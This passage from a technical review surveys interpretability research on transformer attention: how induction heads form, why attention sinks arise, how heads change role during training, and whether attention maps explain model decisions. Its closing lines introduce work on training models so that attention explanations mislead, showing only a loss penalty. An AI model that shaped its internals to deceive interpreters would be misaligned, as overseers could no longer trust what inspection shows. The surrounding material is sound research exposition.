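A jump in the prefix-matching score could come from a few decisive training examples or from many that each contribute a little. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) searched for the examples responsible in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, covering all the training text from around the time the heads emerged. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much a given training example would strengthen or weaken a chosen head.

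The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". The influential examples were spread evenly over the period, although the head scores rose sharply within it.

An even spread is not surprising, because Pythia's training text is shuffled, so the retraining experiments are more informative. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with others from earlier or later in training, and these also worked, always better than random replacements. Induction scores kept rising even when the researchers ignored the gradients from 95% of the examples in that interval. Deleting the influential examples delayed the induction heads and repeating them made the heads form earlier, but the scores eventually reached similar levels either way.

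This is strong evidence against a special trigger in the data, but it doesn't show that attention itself changes gradually. Steady training can end in a rapid rise when two parts of a network speed up each other's learning, as in the model of Zucchet and colleagues. The previous-token head and the induction head may depend on each other in this way.

The same interventions also changed in-context learning. The models gained less from context when Chen and colleagues held back the induction heads, and more when they strengthened them. These experiments during training add to the evidence from ablating finished models, though repetitive text could also teach a model other ways to use its context.

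Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, found that a more thorough change to the data can nearly prevent induction heads from forming. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters and changed how much certain tokens counted in the loss. The chosen tokens were mostly those that complete a pair already seen in the text, like the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". Each setting had four runs:

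| Weight of these tokens in the loss | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than in ordinary training |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three |

The two studies are compatible, because induction heads seem to need repetition but not any particular examples of it. Chen and colleagues removed at most a tenth of the examples, and only temporarily, so plenty of repetition remained. Wang and Murfet gave no reward for predicting repeated pairs at any point in training.

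### A circuit that survives a reset

If induction heads appear once their parts are ready, they should appear sooner in a model that already has those parts. Fittschen and colleagues tested this in November 2026, using 12-layer models with 127 million parameters. They trained a model on one body of text, then replaced the components tied to particular words, which were the tokenizer, token vectors and output layer. They kept the parameters of the attention and feed-forward layers and trained the model again on English.

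After 10 million words of the second training, models first trained on English had a perplexity up to 45% lower than models trained from scratch. Training first on German or Turkish lowered perplexity almost as much (35% and 37%), so most of the advantage didn't depend on having learned English. Training first on an artificial language of matching brackets, which had produced no induction heads, lowered it by only 11%.

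In a longer run, the English-trained model's advantage peaked while it was the only model with induction heads. The advantage mostly disappeared as the models starting from scratch formed their own, after about 15 to 30 million words. The inherited heads also reappeared in the same places across runs, whereas models without the English training formed them in different places each time.

To test whether the circuit caused the advantage, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the prepared model into a random one. In the reverse experiment, they gave the same parts new random values in the prepared model. The table shows how much of the perplexity advantage each model had after 30 million words:

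| Parts | Copied into a random model | Randomised in the prepared model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer, four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer, all six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer, six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The first layer matters because its feed-forward part writes the same vector at every position, which the previous-token heads use to attend by position regardless of the word. Once the first layer is in place, copying the two previous-token heads helps more than copying the four induction heads. In the prepared model, however, removing the induction heads does more damage than removing the previous-token heads.

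Copied parameters might still carry some knowledge of language, so Fittschen and colleagues wrote a circuit by hand into a random model, using measurements from the prepared model but none of its parameters. After 30 million words, the model with the handwritten circuit had a median perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the fully prepared model and 88.4 for an unprepared model. A working circuit removes the delay before induction heads form, but by 300 million words the advantage of first training on English had shrunk to about 1%.

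These experiments also put the famous window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in perspective. Converting between tokens and training steps gives roughly the following:

| Models | Tokens read when induction heads form | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | 2.5 to 5 billion | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, Pythia | About 3 billion | 1,400 to 1,500 |
| Fittschen and colleagues, from scratch | 21 to 42 million | 1,300 to 2,600 |

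The amounts of text differ by a factor of about 100, but the numbers of steps are much closer. The number of steps may therefore predict the timing better than the amount of text does, although the models also differ in size, data and learning rate.

How sudden the event looks also depends on the length of the run. The window takes up 1% or 2% of training for Olsson and colleagues' large models but a quarter of it for their small ones, which were trained on only 10 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saved the large models only each time the number of steps doubled, so at most one checkpoint per model falls inside the window.

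### Local attention as a working part

In one sense, these models do learn to use nearby words before distant ones. Before the window, the loss in Olsson and colleagues' models largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text. After the window, the loss kept falling beyond that point, so the models had begun to use more distant words.

However, local attention doesn't disappear. When Fittschen and colleagues switched off both previous-token heads in a trained model, the prefix-matching score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01. In the patched Pythia checkpoints, copying a repeated string also required both kinds of head.

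The previous-token head seems to develop partly because the induction head uses it. When Wang and Murfet gave repeated pairs no weight in the loss, previous-token scores stayed low too. Gibson and colleagues found another reason in their Markov chains, where the previous state was already a weak clue to the next one. In language models, a similar clue could start the previous-token head, and the induction head could then strengthen it.

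The change is therefore better described as an addition than as a replacement. A previous-token head already attends sequentially, at a fixed lag of one, and the induction head adds a second stripe that depends on the first. Whether any single head changes from local attention to induction is a separate question, and answering it would require maps of individual heads at closely spaced points in training. The averages of Mistry and colleagues show recency growing in the heads that favour the next item, whereas a simple replacement would make it shrink.

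The new stripe also depends on the text. In GPT-2, the strongest induction head attends mostly to the first token on a random list, and the stripe appears only when the list repeats. On text with little repetition, a map of the same head could therefore fail to show that it had learned to step through a sequence. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked both attention to the first token and induction heads in three models with about a billion parameters, and found that the two did not develop in a single transition.

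## Language models in later training: first-token attention and the turnover of heads

By the end of training, the most common attention map in a large language model is often a vertical line at the left edge, because nearly every position attends to the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that give this token more than 0.8 of their weight on average. These attention sinks made up 46% of the heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) and 78% in the largest (405 billion).

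When Barbero and colleagues trained small models without a special start marker, 65% of the heads still became sinks on whichever token came first, by a looser threshold of 0.3. A map averaged over all heads can therefore show mostly sinks, even if a few heads attend to the tokens in order.

### A head can't attend to nothing

Softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head always outputs a weighted average of value vectors. Suppose a head should return the average of the earlier values at a trigger token and add nothing otherwise. If the values are 2, 4 and 6, no choice of weights can bring the output below 2. The values can't be set to zero, because the head uses them at the trigger token. But if the first token has a value of 0 and gets 98% of the weight, with the rest spread evenly over the others, the output falls to 0.08.

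*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that a one-layer softmax model can do this task almost perfectly only if it puts almost all its attention weight on the first token at nearly every position except the trigger. Trained models behaved as predicted. Models with ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, did the task about equally well with almost no weight on the first token.

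The proof covers one artificial task, in which the first token is the only one without content, but some heads in real models work this way. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The marker's value vector is very small, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

If sinks exist because they let heads add nothing, they should disappear when heads have another way to do so. A gate provides one by multiplying each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's hidden state. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites an earlier result in which such a gate cut first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In the paper's own comparison, models without the gate developed strong first-token attention during training,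 and models with it developed much less.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026) also trained gated models, based on a 7-billion-parameter design. Gates that depended on the current hidden state removed most sinks and barely changed perplexity, while gates that depended only on the position or the token's embedding left strong sinks in place. This is good evidence that heads use sinks as an off switch, because a gate can take over that role only if it responds to the context.

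### Keeping tokens apart

Barbero and colleagues propose that heads attending mostly to the first token benefit the whole network by slowing the mixing of information between positions. Each attention layer adds to this mixing, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. If sinks form for this reason, they should be more common in models with more layers or longer contexts.

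The Llama figures fit the prediction, but those models differ in more than depth. A controlled experiment on context length by Barbero and colleagues is more convincing. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training sequences. None of the models had sinks at the start of training. Those trained on 128-token sequences formed almost none, and longer sequences generally produced more, although the final losses were similar.

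They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the hidden states when they removed the start marker. This is weaker evidence, because a model that always had the marker in training may behave oddly without it. In one of their own small models, removing the marker eliminated the sinks but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

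The two explanations are compatible. A head may attend to the first token because there is no useful information for it to retrieve from other tokens, and the network may benefit because heads in this state don't mix information across tokens. Neither explains how so many heads identify the first token regardless of which word it is.

### How heads recognise the first token

Sun and colleagues traced how attention to the first token arises in pretrained Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers process it in much the same way in every prompt. One or two early feed-forward layers then write enormous values into a few entries of its vector. Normalisation scales the vector back down before the next attention layer, but those few entries still dominate, so the vector is nearly the same whichever word comes first. The first token's key is therefore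 almost constant, and a head can learn queries that match it in any text. In all seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed these extreme values when placed first.

In Llama-2-7B, the length of the first token's vector jumps at the same layer where the sink appears. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) takes this as a sign that the large vector triggers the sink. But extreme values don't seem to be necessary. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with extra normalisation, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of sink heads fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

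Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found another exception in Qwen3. For 10 of 50 prompts, the sink appeared at layer 3, but the extreme values didn't appear until layer 6. Across several models, they found that the overall pattern of variation in the hidden states changed two or three layers before a sink appeared. Editing that pattern weakened later sinks in some models and strengthened them in another. These results concern successive layers in a single pass through the network, so they don't show what happens first during training.

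*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints of Pythia to compare the sink pattern with a measure of how strongly a head damps the signals passing through it. In 202 of the 213 sink heads that ended up damping signals, the pattern formed before the damping or at the same time. This is some evidence that a head's attention map can look finished while its effect is still developing.

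Sinks also keep spreading long after a model has learned to use its context. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, 46% of heads were sinks in a model trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 63% in one trained on 200 billion. The proportion at a given checkpoint also depends on the learning rate and, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), on the choice of optimiser.

### Sinks spread after induction heads form

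In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu tracked both kinds of head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Xu reports ten checkpoints per model, although the limitations section gives eight for OLMoE. Xu describes both OLMo and OLMoE as trained on DCLM, a collection of web text.

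Xu classified the heads using 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence has a random pair A B somewhere in the filler and a second A at the end. Attention from the final A to B indicates an induction head. Attention to the earlier A indicates a duplicate-token head, and attention to the first token of the sequence indicates a sink. Other classes cover attention to the previous token, the current token and nearby tokens.

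A head's selectivity for a target is its attention weight on that target divided by a baseline for other positions. Xu assigns each head to the class for which its selectivity is highest, if that selectivity exceeds 30. But for the induction circuit, Xu includes every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50, even if it scores higher for another class. Otherwise, some of the few induction heads would be counted among the many sinks.

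A head can meet these thresholds with a small share of its attention. If the baseline is the average weight on the other 255 positions, a head reaches a selectivity of 30 with about 11% of its weight on the target and 50 with about 16%. Xu's sinks therefore include some that are much weaker than those in the Llama heads that exceed 0.8. The thresholds are still far above noise, since 99% of Pythia's selectivity values for random targets were about 2 or lower.

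The table shows how many tokens each model had read at the first checkpoint that met each condition:

| Model | At least 3 induction heads | At least 10% sinks | At least 50% sinks | Final share of sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 6 billion | 300 billion | 58% |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion | 81% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion | 76% |

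In the two models that Xu labels as DCLM-trained, sinks appear in half of all heads after about 11 and 21 times as many tokens as three induction heads take to form.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the milestones, though, because three heads is a much lower threshold than half of all heads. With the 10% milestone, OLMoE's gap shrinks to a factor of two and Pythia's disappears at this checkpoint spacing. In addition, OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed earlier than the table indicates. The data clearly show that most sinks form after the first induction heads, but not that the first sinks do.

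OLMo's share of sinks rises from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. Xu sampled no checkpoints in between, and the two are 70,000 training steps apart, so the rise could have been steady. It is steeper than in the other two models, but with one training run per model, Xu can't tell whether the data, the architecture or chance is responsible.

### The layers without sinks

No head in the first two layers (0 and 1) qualified as a sink at any checkpoint in any of the three models. In Pythia, no head in layers 2 or 3 did either. Sinks became common in the middle layers first, and layer 2 acquired them only after 264 billion tokens in OLMo and about 2.5 trillion in OLMoE.

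Xu calls the absence of sinks in layers 0 and 1 an architectural limit. Sun and colleagues' account suggests that the sinks are absent because early layers have to make the first token recognisable before later heads can use it. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the extreme values appear at the end of the second layer, too late for attention in the first two layers to use them.

But the limit has exceptions. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer, and Ran-Milo's one-layer models must form sinks. In both cases the sequence begins with a special marker, which a head can recognise without earlier layers. Repeating Xu's test with and without such a marker would show whether the marker explains the difference.

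### Heads that lose the induction pattern

Xu also screened every head again at each checkpoint and compared the first set of heads that passed the induction screen with the final set. Of the heads in either set, 33% were in both for Pythia and OLMo, and 29% for OLMoE.

In OLMo, the low overlap came entirely from heads that developed the pattern later. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely, with selectivities falling from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1. By contrast, no head that became a sink stopped being one, and the number of sinks in OLMoE rose from 4 to 176 at a threshold of 50.

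A head could lose the pattern and still contribute to induction, so Xu zeroed the outputs of selected heads and measured how often the model still predicted B after the second A. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Heads removed | Final pattern | When the circuit formed | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early induction heads | Sink | −10.2 | +0.3 |
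| OLMoE: one former induction head | Sink | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: another former induction head | Duplicate-token | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: a head that never showed induction | Duplicate-token | Not reported | −3.2 |

The heads that became sinks no longer mattered for this task, but both duplicate-token heads did, even though they would fail the induction screen. Accuracy at the end of training was only about 4–5%, so a loss of 3 points is large. With accuracy this low, a single control can also be misleading, so Xu compared each result with four to eight random removals from the same layers. For the last head in the table, random removals lowered accuracy by only about 0.5 points.

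Xu's explanation is that a duplicate-token head finds the earlier A, the first step of the position-based route to induction. A head that switches from induction to duplicate detection would therefore stay in the circuit with a different role. This is plausible, but the ablations show only that the head matters, not that a later head uses the position it found. OLMoE is the only model in which heads changed in this way, so the rule is based on very few cases.

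### Tracing heads backwards

Researchers often pick the clearest heads from the final map and trace them back through the checkpoints. Much of the final circuit can be found early in training this way. Two of OLMo's three final induction heads already passed the screen after 10 billion tokens, or 0.3% of training.

But a backward trace leaves out every head that was important early and then changed. In OLMoE it would miss the two strongest early induction heads, so the early circuit would look weaker than it was. Tracing forwards from an early checkpoint includes heads that later drop out. Both methods miss heads that contribute without ever showing the chosen pattern, such as the last head in the table.

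Even when a head lasts, its attention map may not show the first change in the head. The outputs of the head that ended training as Pythia's strongest induction head became much more varied after about 0.5 billion tokens. The head's induction selectivity was still below 4 at 1 billion tokens and had risen to 172 by 6 billion.

Screening all the heads at every checkpoint solves part of the problem. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) did this for models of up to 3 billion parameters, averaging the prefix-matching scores of the 2% of heads that scored highest at each checkpoint. They also traced the twelve heads that were strongest at the final checkpoint back through earlier ones.

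One of the models started with four layers and grew by copying layers during training. Its twelve final heads descended from four original ones. Ten of the twelve came from two of those four, both of which already had high scores before the first copying. Tracing ancestry is the right way to find where the final heads came from, but finding which heads mattered at an earlier stage would also require listing the strongest heads at that stage and removing them from the model as it was then.

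### When disrupting sinks does harm

Xu's ablations show that some sinks don't matter for induction, but those sinks may matter for other tasks. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this on memory tasks like those in the recall experiments. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. Besides free recall, they used a running-span task, in which the models had to name only the last few words, from one to seven.

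The training answers for free recall were in random order, but the models still learned to start with the first word and continue forwards. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, started anywhere in the list. Salvatore and colleagues therefore attribute the primacy effect partly to the causal mask, and they suspect that attention sinks also contribute.

To disrupt the sinks, they applied dropout to whole attention layers containing heads with more than 0.8 of their weight on the first token. Dropout randomly removes part of a network's activity. In free recall, performance fell most for the first word, which removed the primacy effect, and the GPT-2 models also recalled fewer words from the rest of the list. The effect on Llama was small and limited to the beginning of the list. Performance on running span did not change significantly in any model.

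Salvatore and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on both tasks together, and these models recalled the beginning and end of the list well, but not the middle. Disrupting the sinks eliminated this U-shaped recall curve. In a third kind of task, the models had to continue a short excerpt from a list of symbols. Disrupting the sinks worsened the GPT-2 models' performance when the excerpt could come from anywhere in the list, but not when it usually came from near the end.

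Because the dropout affected whole layers, it may also have disrupted heads with other functions. A control with the smaller GPT-2 partly addresses this. Disrupting attention to the first position reduced recall throughout the list, while disrupting attention to other positions reduced it only for nearby words. Running span is also easier because it requires recalling at most seven recent words, so damage of any kind might affect it less.

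The result doesn't show that the first token holds information about the list. If a sink keeps a head from adding anything, disrupting it could make the head add irrelevant material, which would do more harm when the model has 64 words to recall. Xu's intervention, by contrast, silenced the heads completely, which should change little if they were already adding almost nothing. Other researchers think that sinks carry information, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on both sides. An experiment could test this by setting the first token's value vectors to zero without changing the attention weights. If free recall survived, the sinks would be useful mainly for keeping heads from adding anything, but if it failed, the models would be using something stored at the first position.

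## Sorting, bracket matching and text classification: equal accuracy with different attention

Different attention weights can give the same weighted average of value vectors. Suppose three positions have values of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (0, 1, 0) give an output of 1, but so do weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5), which skip the middle position, and equal weights of one third. The first map could look like a precise step in an algorithm and the last like the map of an untrained network, but later layers receive the same output from all three.

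This arithmetic shows only that another map could produce the same output. Whether training would lead a network to that map depends on the task.

### How far the weights can move

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that this freedom is common in long sequences. If the value vectors have $d$ entries, keeping the head's output fixed puts $d$ conditions on the $n$ weights, and the weights must also sum to 1. That leaves at least $n-d-1$ independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions.

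Sharp maps can change less without changing the output, because a weight near zero can hardly fall any further. If a head puts all its weight on one position, another map can replace it only if the value vector there is a weighted average of the others. In the example, equal weights on 0 and 2 also give an output of 1, but only weights of (0, 0, 1) give an output of 2. When value vectors have dozens of entries, one is probably seldom an exact average of the others, so a clean diagonal should be harder to replace than a blurred map.

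The proof also treats the weights as freely adjustable, whereas a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts an alternative map only if the head could compute it.

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In the example, every set of weights with an output of 1 reduces to (0, 0.2, 0.4). These numbers don't sum to 1, and the largest is at position 3 even if the head attended only to position 2. Effective attention is therefore a poor guide to where a head attended, but it can reveal weight that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, it removed a peak of attention on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. *On Explaining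 with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines another version that is identifiable and keeps the weights a probability distribution.

A simpler correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, less than the 0.5 from a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured contributions this way in BERT, using each value vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it. Separator tokens received large weights but contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for these tokens and −0.06 for ordinary words, which fits the idea that attending to certain tokens effectively turns a head off.

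Rarer words also had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). In a German-to-English translation network, the weighted lengths matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did. A map of contributions can thus show an alignment that is hard to see in the weights, but it leaves out direction, so two large contributions that cancel each other still look important.

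### Sorting lists of numbers

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studied transformers with one layer and no feed-forward part. Each list contained ten different numbers from 0 to 50, followed by a separator, and the network had to write the numbers in ascending order. An averaged attention map reveals little about this task, as with Aitken and colleagues' sorting task, and the study examined the network's parameters instead.

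From the parameters of each head, they calculated two tables:

- The query-key (QK) table has an attention score for every pair of tokens, one as the current token and one as the token it might attend to.
- The output-value (OV) table shows how attending to a given token raises or lowers the score of each possible output.

These tables apply to every list, so they can show a rule based on content. In the trained networks, QK scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the OV table mainly makes the network more likely to output the number it attends to. If the network has just written 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15, it attends mostly to 12 and copies it.

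A network with one head learned to sort perfectly by about training step 100. Around step 1,000, its accuracy stayed the same, but regular stripes appeared in the OV table and the combined rank of the two tables (the number of independent rows they contain) fell.

Urdshals and Urdshals also tracked the local learning coefficient, which estimates how much the parameters can vary without making the loss much worse. The coefficient is the exponent $\lambda$ when the volume of nearby parameter settings with loss within $\epsilon$ of the current loss shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. A lower value indicates a simpler solution. The coefficient dropped slightly as the stripes formed. It is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in training hasn't reached, so comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable than individual values.

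With two heads, the later change was larger. The heads at first copied overlapping ranges of numbers, then split the numbers into separate ranges, and the coefficient fell. The loss on lists like those in training also fell, so the reorganisation helped, but accuracy was already too high to show the improvement. The heads also split the numbers without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that researchers often credit with simplifying networks.

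When the average gap between numbers was smaller, the networks divided the numbers among their heads into more, smaller ranges. To separate close numbers, a head's scores have to change steeply from one number to the next, which is easier over a smaller range. The steepness multiplied by the average gap stayed roughly constant while the gap varied by a factor of more than ten.

In ordinary training lists, neighbouring numbers in sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. When the researchers favoured lists with smaller gaps, averaging 2.2, the two heads began to divide the numbers between them. Later, one head instead copied numbers across the whole range, while the other lowered the scores of the numbers it attended to, a behaviour called copy suppression that also occurs in GPT-2.

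These two heads had similar QK tables, so they attended to much the same numbers, but they had opposite effects. From the attention maps alone, one head could easily look like a redundant copy of the other. Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and slightly raised the loss, which suggests that the head made the network a little more confident in correct answers.

The arrangement also depended on what the network had learned before. A network that had divided the numbers switched to copy suppression when trained further on closely spaced lists, but a network with copy suppression kept it when trained further on ordinary lists. Two networks can therefore finish training on the same data with different arrangements. The study provides less evidence about chance differences between runs, because it compared only three random starts for the main two-head design. The number of ranges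 varied by at most one across those three.

### Matching brackets with almost any map

In a Dyck language, every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" isn't. The well-known algorithm for this task keeps a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes the top one when it reaches a closing bracket. To predict the next closing bracket, a program needs only the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that attended to exactly that position.

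Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found that this pattern is not typical. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four brackets open at once. All the networks predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention maps didn't resemble a stack.

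The maps also differed from one another. Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 random starts and added up the squared differences between the maps of each pair on the same string. The sum averaged 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for maps of random weights. Training did not reward unusual attention, so ordinary training on this task does find many different maps.

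Even uniform attention can solve the task if the value vectors cancel in the right way. Suppose the first layer has worked out the depth of each bracket, meaning how many brackets are open at that point. Each value vector then has one entry per depth. An opening square bracket adds 1 at its depth and an opening round bracket adds −1, and each closing bracket adds the opposite of its partner. For the string "[()", this gives:

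| Bracket | Entry for depth 1 | Entry for depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 |
| ( | 0 | −1 |
| ) | 0 | 1 |
| Average with uniform attention | 0.33 | 0 |

The round brackets cancel, and the square bracket remains. Later layers can use the sign of the deepest nonzero entry to determine the closing bracket, in this case "]". Wen and colleagues confirmed that networks with fixed uniform attention learn the language with over 99% accuracy.

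They proved a more general version of this result for two-layer networks whose first layer supplies only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a network can be optimal at every length only if the contributions of the two brackets in each matched pair cancel. This is because inserting matched pairs never changes which bracket has to close next. If each pair left a small remainder, enough pairs would outweigh the contribution of the bracket that is still open.

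This suggests that the algorithms may vary less than the maps do. Networks with very different attention could all be cancelling matched pairs, some by attending elsewhere and others by balancing the pairs' values. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer in one such form, the average difference between maps fell to 0.24. So some of the variety in the ordinary networks probably comes from what the first layer stores at each position. But other first-layer designs and learning rates still gave clearly different maps.

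Networks that were equally accurate on short strings differed in accuracy on long ones. Wen and colleagues tested them on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Networks whose matched pairs cancelled less completely did worse, and adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved their accuracy. Measuring cancellation requires both the attention weights and the value vectors, so an attention heat map might not show the difference.

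The same paper also proves that two transformers with different functions can have an identical weight matrix at the same position. Inspecting a single matrix is therefore no more reliable in principle than inspecting a single attention map. The proof constructs both networks by deleting weights from a much larger random network, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a pair. It also doesn't count against studies that trace how several components work together.

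### Moving attention in a film review

The best-known dispute about attention maps concerns text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether words with high attention weights are responsible for a classifier's decision. Most of their networks had a recurrent encoder that read the text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer.

They first compared attention with the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each word would affect the prediction. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.37 for film reviews, but only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both tasks. Agreement was probably lower in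 the recurrent networks because their encoders mix information between positions.

Next, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that hardly overlapped with the originals. In one negative review, the original attention was mostly on "waste", but moving it to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights often made little difference either. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words identify the positive cases.

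The search's success is unsurprising because a prediction between two classes comes down to one number. Keeping that number fixed puts only one condition on the weights, besides the requirement that they sum to 1. The film reviews had 179 words on average, and for a review of that length the weights can still change in 177 independent directions. Jain and Wallace adjusted the weights separately for each text and held the rest of the network fixed. They acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

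Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. It usually didn't, even in networks that attended to about ten sentences or fewer. Removing the highest weight did usually have more effect than removing a randomly chosen one, so the attention maps contained some information about which inputs mattered.

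They then removed attention weights until the decision changed, once in order of attention and once in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. A better ranking should need fewer removals. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In networks without an encoder, attention generally did as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for simple networks and suggests that attention weights are a better guide when each vector represents one word.

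### Could a network learn the other map?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that freely edited weights are not an explanation that any model has offered. They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training networks with the weights fixed at uniform. They then trained a single network for each task to imitate the original predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

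| Task | Ordinary attention | Uniform attention | Attention trained to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews (Stanford) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| News articles | 0.964 | 0.960 | Not tested |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | Not tested |

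Attention hardly matters in the last two tasks, so being able to change it easily there proves little. In the other four, a network could learn different attention without losing accuracy. The differences averaged 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap. Pushing them close to the maximum lowered the diabetes score to 0.64, but the IMDb score only to 0.885, still slightly above the score with uniform attention. How much attention can change without hurting the score therefore depends heavily on the task.

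Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight ordinary networks per task from different random starts. The networks' attention was similar from run to run on the Stanford film reviews, but it already varied a good deal on hospital notes for patients without diabetes. This makes the variation that Jain and Wallace found on those notes less remarkable.

Their most informative test moved the finished weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help there too:

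| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | IMDb | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| From the ordinary recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| From a network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The simpler network did better with the ordinary weights than with weights it learned itself. It did badly with the altered weights on three tasks, although those weights worked well in the networks that had learned them. Those networks can move information from an important word to another position and then attend to that position, which the simpler network can't do. This is good evidence that ordinary attention picks out informative words, as we would also expect from the training of the translation networks.

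(The exception is anaemia. The altered attention was closer to the original there, and Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telling words make it hard to replace.)

### Copying without the diagonal

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested the same possibility on tasks where the correct position is known. They chose a set of forbidden positions for each output and added a penalty to the loss:

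$$-\lambda\ln\Big(1-\sum_{s\in F}\alpha_s\Big)$$

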